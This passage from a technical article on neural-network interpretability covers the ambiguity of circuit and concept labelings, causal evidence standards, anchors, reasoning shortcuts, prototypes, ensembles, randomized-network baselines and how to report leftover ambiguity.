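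The 73.2% figure may overstate how much good explanations disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate at choosing the right name, little better than guessing. A stricter minimum accuracy would have excluded them. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to replicate it on a second model but had not yet done so.

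### Stricter criteria or useful explanations

Researchers have responded to this non-uniqueness in two main ways. One is to demand more evidence before accepting an explanation. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses a three-step hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out how much evidence a claim needs. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the steps are:

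1. **Association.** A direction's readings predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal is readable from the layer.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the direction changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the direction can control refusal on the tested prompts.
3. **Counterfactual.** On a particular prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

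Evidence from one step doesn't establish a claim at a higher step. A successful swap shows that changing a direction is sufficient to change the output. It doesn't show that the direction is the only one with this effect, or that it is necessary, since another part of the network might produce the same behavior without it. The paper recommends both restoring a part of the network to see whether the behavior returns and disrupting it to see whether the behavior disappears. Ruling out other directions with the same effect requires separate tests.

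Its pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. Common examples of such wording were "encodes" and "the circuit" rather than "a circuit". Claim strength was rated mainly from wording, so the result is about how researchers describe their findings and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit is simple, but they see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. In their experiments, this preference also didn't single out one explanation. A more promising criterion would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any part. They also suggest requiring several independent kinds of evidence, but doubt that a unique explanation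 is always achievable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

The other, pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. On this view, having 159 mappings is not a problem in itself. This seems right when the explanations give the same predictions for everything a researcher plans to do. For example, the two exclusive-or formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 are equally useful for changing the network's output, as long as the researcher keeps to one convention.

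*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* objects that a label's success on a test supports further uses only if the test rules out other explanations of that success under which the label would fail later. For example, the label "true" would pass a test on encyclopedia text even if the direction represented what the speaker believes, because the two usually match in such text. The pragmatist can reply that the test was badly chosen, but choosing a better one requires knowing which rival explanations remain.

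The uniqueness a researcher needs also depends on the task. The position paper suggests that a two-class classifier requires a representation known only up to an invertible linear map plus a constant shift, because these changes don't affect whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. Steering a model's behavior may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. A true/false monitor also requires the direction's sign, which interchange interventions can't determine.

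## Adding anchors and reporting what stays ambiguous

An anchor is evidence from outside the mutual definitions, such as labeled examples, that fixes one concept's place. The known answers that Burns and colleagues used to orient their probes were an anchor, and so was the clause about sunburn and frost. Getting an anchor requires labeling examples or running experiments, so it helps to know in advance which one will rule out the most labelings. If some ambiguity remains, the researcher has to report it and decide whether it matters.

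### Choosing the next anchor

Eight labelings of the four weather directions, A to H in the section on counting, satisfy "hot opposes cold" and "wet opposes dry". If labeled reports show that (1, 1) is "hot", only A and C remain. In both, (−1, −1) is "cold", so adding an anchor for "cold" would still leave two labelings. They differ in which of the other two directions is "wet", so adding an anchor for "wet" would leave one.

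We can make this comparison before collecting any evidence. Suppose N labelings are equally likely, and n_j of them predict answer j to a question. Answer j then has probability n_j/N and leaves n_j labelings, so the expected number left is

Σ n_j² / N.

| Question | Labelings left | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| Is (1, 1) "hot"? | 2 if yes, 6 if no | 5 |
| Is the report with activation (0, 2) hot or cold? | 4 for either answer | 4 |
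| Is that report hot or cold, and is it wet or dry? | 2 for each of four answers | 2 |
| Which direction is "hot"? | 2 for each of four answers | 2 |

Answering each of the last two questions takes two yes/no labels, either for both properties of one report or for the temperature of two suitable reports. A yes/no label provides at most one bit, so narrowing eight labelings to one takes at least three labels.

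The best label to collect next depends on which labelings remain. If the report with activation (0, 2) is hot and dry, A and H remain. Labeling a report with activation (0, −2) would not help choose between them, because both label it cold and wet. They differ on (−2, 0), which is cold and dry under A but hot and wet under H, so labeling that one report is enough to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, similarly suggests choosing the tests that most reduce uncertainty about the explanation.

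An anchor that isn't needed to choose between labelings can still reveal a mistake. If labeled examples put "hot" at (1, 1) and "cold" at (1, −1), no labeling fits, so an example or a definition must be wrong. A researcher who collects only the minimum number of anchors can't make this check.

Preferring simpler explanations cannot replace an anchor when a symmetry connects the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a network in which two neurons each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Three circuits reproduce this behavior: the first neuron alone, the second neuron alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves the two single-neuron circuits, and no preference that treats the neurons alike can choose between them. Interventions can show which of the three circuits is correct. When the input is 0, setting either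 neuron to 1 changes the output to 1, and only the circuit with both neurons predicts both results.

### How few anchors are enough

The smallest useful set of anchors is the smallest set of concepts that removes every symmetry, so that no reshuffling of the other concepts keeps all the relations true. For n pairs of opposites, this takes n anchors, one from each pair, because any pair without an anchor can still be swapped. With ten pairs, ten anchors reduce about 3.7 billion possible labelings to one. The first anchor divides the number of labelings by 20, and the last divides it by 2.

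Knowing more relations between concepts can reduce the number of anchors needed. Three pairs of opposites need three anchors if we know only which concepts are opposites. If we also know the cosines between the pairs, and these are nonzero and differ in absolute value, only two labelings remain. They disagree about every concept, so any single anchor is enough.

When several sets of directions match the definitions, the anchors also have to identify the right set. With one pair of opposite directions for windy and calm and another for sunny and cloudy, 48 labelings satisfied the two definitions about hot, cold, wet and dry. Anchoring "hot" leaves six of them, and anchoring "wet" as well leaves one.

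Dictionaries pose a related problem because they define words using other words. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) asked how many words someone must already know to learn all the others from their definitions. They drew each dictionary as a graph with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. A set of known words is enough exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a circle contains no known words, each definition in it uses an unknown word from the same circle, so the reader can't learn any of those words from their definitions.

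To find a small set, the researchers repeatedly removed words that define no other words until only the dictionary's "Kernel" was left. They then searched the Kernel for the smallest sufficient set, which no known method can find quickly for every graph.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
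| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain 1.3 to 1.5% of the words, although the sets found for WordNet and Merriam-Webster are only close to the smallest possible. Each dictionary has one Kernel but a vast number of smallest sets, so someone choosing anchors this way could pick the set whose concepts are easiest to label.

The dictionary measure differs from the number of anchors needed to remove every symmetry. A dictionary could define both "red" and "blue" as "a color". A reader who knows "color" can look up both words, so both count as learned in the graph, but swapping them leaves both definitions true. The final weather theory in the section on counting has only one fitting labeling and needs no anchors, even though "hot" and "cold" still define each other. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also ignored word order and grammar and used only the first meaning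 of each word, so their numbers don't show that the definitions are precise enough to identify every concept.

A small set of anchors can also make the chains of definitions long. In Merriam-Webster, some words are 14 steps from the Kernel and at least that far from any smaller set inside it. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, a chain of 14 would be correct only about 87% of the time. Adding anchors along the chains would shorten them.

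### Labels and reconstruction during training

Someone who is still training a network can also change what it learns. This matters for reasoning shortcuts, because a network that has merged pedestrians with red lights doesn't contain separate concepts to rename.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training examples. Another is reconstruction, which trains a second network to rebuild the input from the learned concepts. This excludes shortcuts that merge different combinations of concepts, because the second network can't rebuild different inputs from the same learned concepts.

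Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, calculated how many maps from true to learned concepts remain under each remedy. Let n_y be the number of combinations with the answer y, and suppose the researcher labels ν_y of them. The number of maps is then

- Π n_y^(n_y − ν_y) with labels alone, and
- Π (n_y − ν_y)! with labels and reconstruction,

where the products run over all the answers. For exclusive-or on three bits, each of the two answers has four combinations.

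| Labeled combinations per answer | Maps with labels alone | Maps with labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If all the maps are equally likely, reconstruction alone reduces the ambiguity from 16 bits to 9.2 bits. It can't exclude maps that only rename the combinations, and the network trained with reconstruction still learned a shortcut.

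Labels alone have to cover all eight combinations of the three bits, and this number doubles with each additional yes/no concept. Far fewer labels are enough if each learned bit can depend only on its own true bit. Then only the four maps that reverse none or two of the bits fit, and one fully labeled example identifies the correct one.

Reconstruction also requires training another network, and it works best when each concept has a distinct appearance, as digits do. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider it impractical for street scenes, where the second network would have to rebuild the whole background as well as the pedestrian. They also warn that labeling concepts cheaply with large pretrained models can introduce errors, because these models sometimes misidentify basic concepts.

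### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a few labeled examples as prototypes. The network converts each image into a vector, and the prototype for a concept is the average vector of its labeled examples. If z is the vector for a new image and c_k is the prototype for concept k, the network gives that concept the probability

exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − c_j‖²),

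where the sum runs over all the competing concepts j. Images close to the prototype for "7" therefore count as 7s. Training also requires the predictions to satisfy the rules. If the images of each concept form a separate cluster, one labeled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labeling every occurrence of it.

The researchers compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with incomplete sums of even and odd digits. The table gives the macro-F1 score on the digits for three kinds of predictor. The entropy term encourages the network to use all the digits equally often.

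| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and these labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction, these labels and entropy term | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labeled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The poor results with labels for 4 and 9 are surprising because, if the network reads each digit separately, α(4) = 4 determines the other even digits through the equations in the section on counting. Either these networks didn't read the digits separately, or training failed to find the remaining solution. In the second case, having only one solution would not have been enough to ensure correct concepts.

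The comparison also favors prototypes because they included an example of each of the ten digits, while the other labels covered only two. A fairer baseline first trained the network on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies of them. DeepProbLog then scored 0.55, still far below the 0.96 with prototypes.

Prototypes helped much less on BDD-OIA, the dashcam task. With 126 labeled images, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and it varied greatly between runs. On Kand-Logic, a task with colored shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 with examples of every concept to 0.65 when one concept had no examples and 0.42 when two had none.

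### Several tasks that share concepts

A network that uses the same concepts to solve several tasks must satisfy the rules of every task. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs of digits, (4, 5) and (3, 2). The network could learn to predict each pair's sum, its product, or whether the first digit is greater than the second. If it reads each digit separately and in the same way, we can count the maps from digits to concepts that fit.

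| Answers in the training data | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum and comparison | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| sum, product and comparison | 1 |

Four maps fit both the sum and product examples, although the researchers conclude that only the correct one does. Swapping 3 with 2 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 4 and 5. The comparison excludes these swaps because it treats the first and second digits differently.

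Each additional task needs its own answers for the training data, and it may be hard to find a natural task that removes the remaining shortcuts. Using more examples of the original task can take less work. If the only task is addition, including the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 also leaves only one map. The first example determines α(5), and the other equations then determine the rest.

### Ensembles that expose disagreement

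An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task. Differences between their outputs can show which concepts are ambiguous, although an ensemble doesn't remove shortcuts. Suppose that for a scene with a pedestrian, three of five networks output only "red light" and two output only "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives probabilities of 0.6 for the red light and 0.4 for the pedestrian, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If all five give the same output for green lights, the uncertainty about that concept is zero.

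Many single networks can't represent this uncertainty because they predict each concept independently. If such a network gives "red light" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the car might not stop.

The bears method trains an ensemble with a loss term that encourages its members to learn different shortcuts. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten members are enough in practice. The researcher can then request labels for the concepts with the highest uncertainty across the ensemble, which worked better than choosing them by a single network's uncertainty.

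The main drawback is having to train several networks, and the method fails when they all learn the same shortcut. If two labelings are equally likely, five networks that learn independently will all agree 6.25% of the time. They will agree more often if training favors one labeling. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of ambiguity, but agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right.

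### Testing on randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking an interpretability analysis by running all of it on networks with random weights. This check resembles a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

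Suppose a researcher scores a finding on the trained network and repeats the analysis on B randomized networks. If b of these score at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomized networks scores as well as the original network, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. A test of a labeling could score each network by how well its best labeling satisfies the definitions. The test must also repeat the search for directions in each randomized network, because part of the fit may come from the search itself.

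The paper tests linear probes in this way, using 100 randomized versions of each model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better than probes of the randomized versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the randomized baseline only in the middle layers. Much of the relevant information is already in the vectors for individual words, and a random network preserves some of it.

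Randomizing every weight tests whether the finding depends on training at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the later layers tests what training those layers adds. In Pythia-160M, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the locations of places, and the output of the randomized layers still explained about 38%. The final trained layers explained significantly more, which is evidence that the later layers also contribute.

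Another control is to rotate the activations at random. This is useful for testing directions chosen in advance, such as individual neurons. It is of little use for testing a search over all directions, because the search can find the rotated direction and get the same score.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence allows if there is more than one. For mutually defined concepts, a report could cover the following:

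1. **Definitions and anchors.** List the concepts, their relations and the outside evidence, and explain how to measure each one.
2. **Search space.** Give the model, the layer, the inputs, the allowed readouts and the method that produced the directions.
3. **Tolerance.** Decide before the search how large a violation is acceptable. One option is to resample the inputs and keep every labeling whose loss is not reliably higher than the lowest one.
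4. **Remaining labelings.** List them all, or estimate their number if there are too many. Give the ambiguity in bits and identify which concepts can trade places.
5. **Repetitions.** Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and samples of data, including the step that chooses the directions.
6. **Randomized networks.** Run the same analysis on them and report how well their best labelings fit.
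7. **Permitted uses.** Explain which conclusions hold under every remaining labeling.

The choices in the first two steps can make the result look more certain than it is. Allowing only a few candidate directions may leave a single labeling, but that restriction is an assumption, so it belongs in the report. Leaving out a test never reduces the number of exact fits.

The number of bits in step 4 should reflect how likely each labeling is. Two labelings with probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits of ambiguity, compared with 1 bit if they were equally likely. Reporting the ambiguity for each concept is also useful. Under labelings A to H, each concept could belong to any of four directions, so each has 2 bits of ambiguity. The whole labeling has only 3 bits, because assigning one concept to a direction limits where the others can go.

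Here is a short report for the weather network, using the sunburn clause as an anchor for "hot":

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Hot opposes cold, and wet opposes dry. "Opposes" means x₁ = −x₂. |
| Anchor | "Hot" has a higher reading on sunburn than on frost. |
| Search space | Directions in the two-neuron layer whose readings have the same size on all four reports. There are four, ignoring length, and each gets one name. |
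| Tolerance | None, because the activations are exact. |
| Remaining labelings | Eight of 24 satisfy the definitions (3 bits), and two also satisfy the anchor (1 bit). |
| Settled concepts | "Hot" is (1, 1) and "cold" is (−1, −1). |
| Interchangeable concepts | "Wet" and "dry", which belong to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in either order. |
| Repetitions | Seeds don't matter because the search checked all 24 labelings. No one has retrained the network. |
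| Randomized networks | 20 of 20 fit equally well (p = 1). |
| Next anchor | One report known to be wet or dry. |

The search also finds four matching directions in the randomized networks because each neuron computes a weighted sum of temperature and humidity. Two neurons with random weights are almost always enough to recover both properties. The labels "hot" and "cold" can still be correct, but the fit is no evidence that training created these directions. Testing whether the trained network uses them would require an intervention.

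### When leftover ambiguity is harmless

Leftover ambiguity is harmless for a decision if every remaining labeling leads to the same choice on every relevant input. In the sample report, a heat warning depends only on "hot", so it is the same under both labelings, even if "wet" and "dry" are swapped.

The one remaining bit of ambiguity does matter for an ice warning, which is meant for cold, wet weather. Of the ten reports from the place with wet winters, six are cold and wet and two are cold and dry. Labeling A gives a warning for the six cold, wet reports and labeling C gives one for the two cold, dry reports, so they disagree on all eight. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine how much an ambiguity matters.

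The answer can also change when someone uses the network for a new purpose. Marconato and colleagues note that a car may not need to distinguish between types of obstacle if it has to stop for all of them. But the ambulance in the section on counting must distinguish pedestrians from red lights. Anyone who changes the rules has to check the remaining labelings again.

If the labelings disagree and no further anchor is available, a monitor can err on the side of caution by raising an alarm whenever any labeling warrants one. The ice monitor would then give eight warnings instead of six. If A is correct, two of them are unnecessary, but the monitor misses no icy weather. The same policy doesn't work for a lie detector that cannot tell "true" from "false". Every assertion would be false under one of the two labelings, so the alarm would go off every time. To be useful, such a detector needs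 an anchor, such as a set of statements that the researcher already knows to be true or false.
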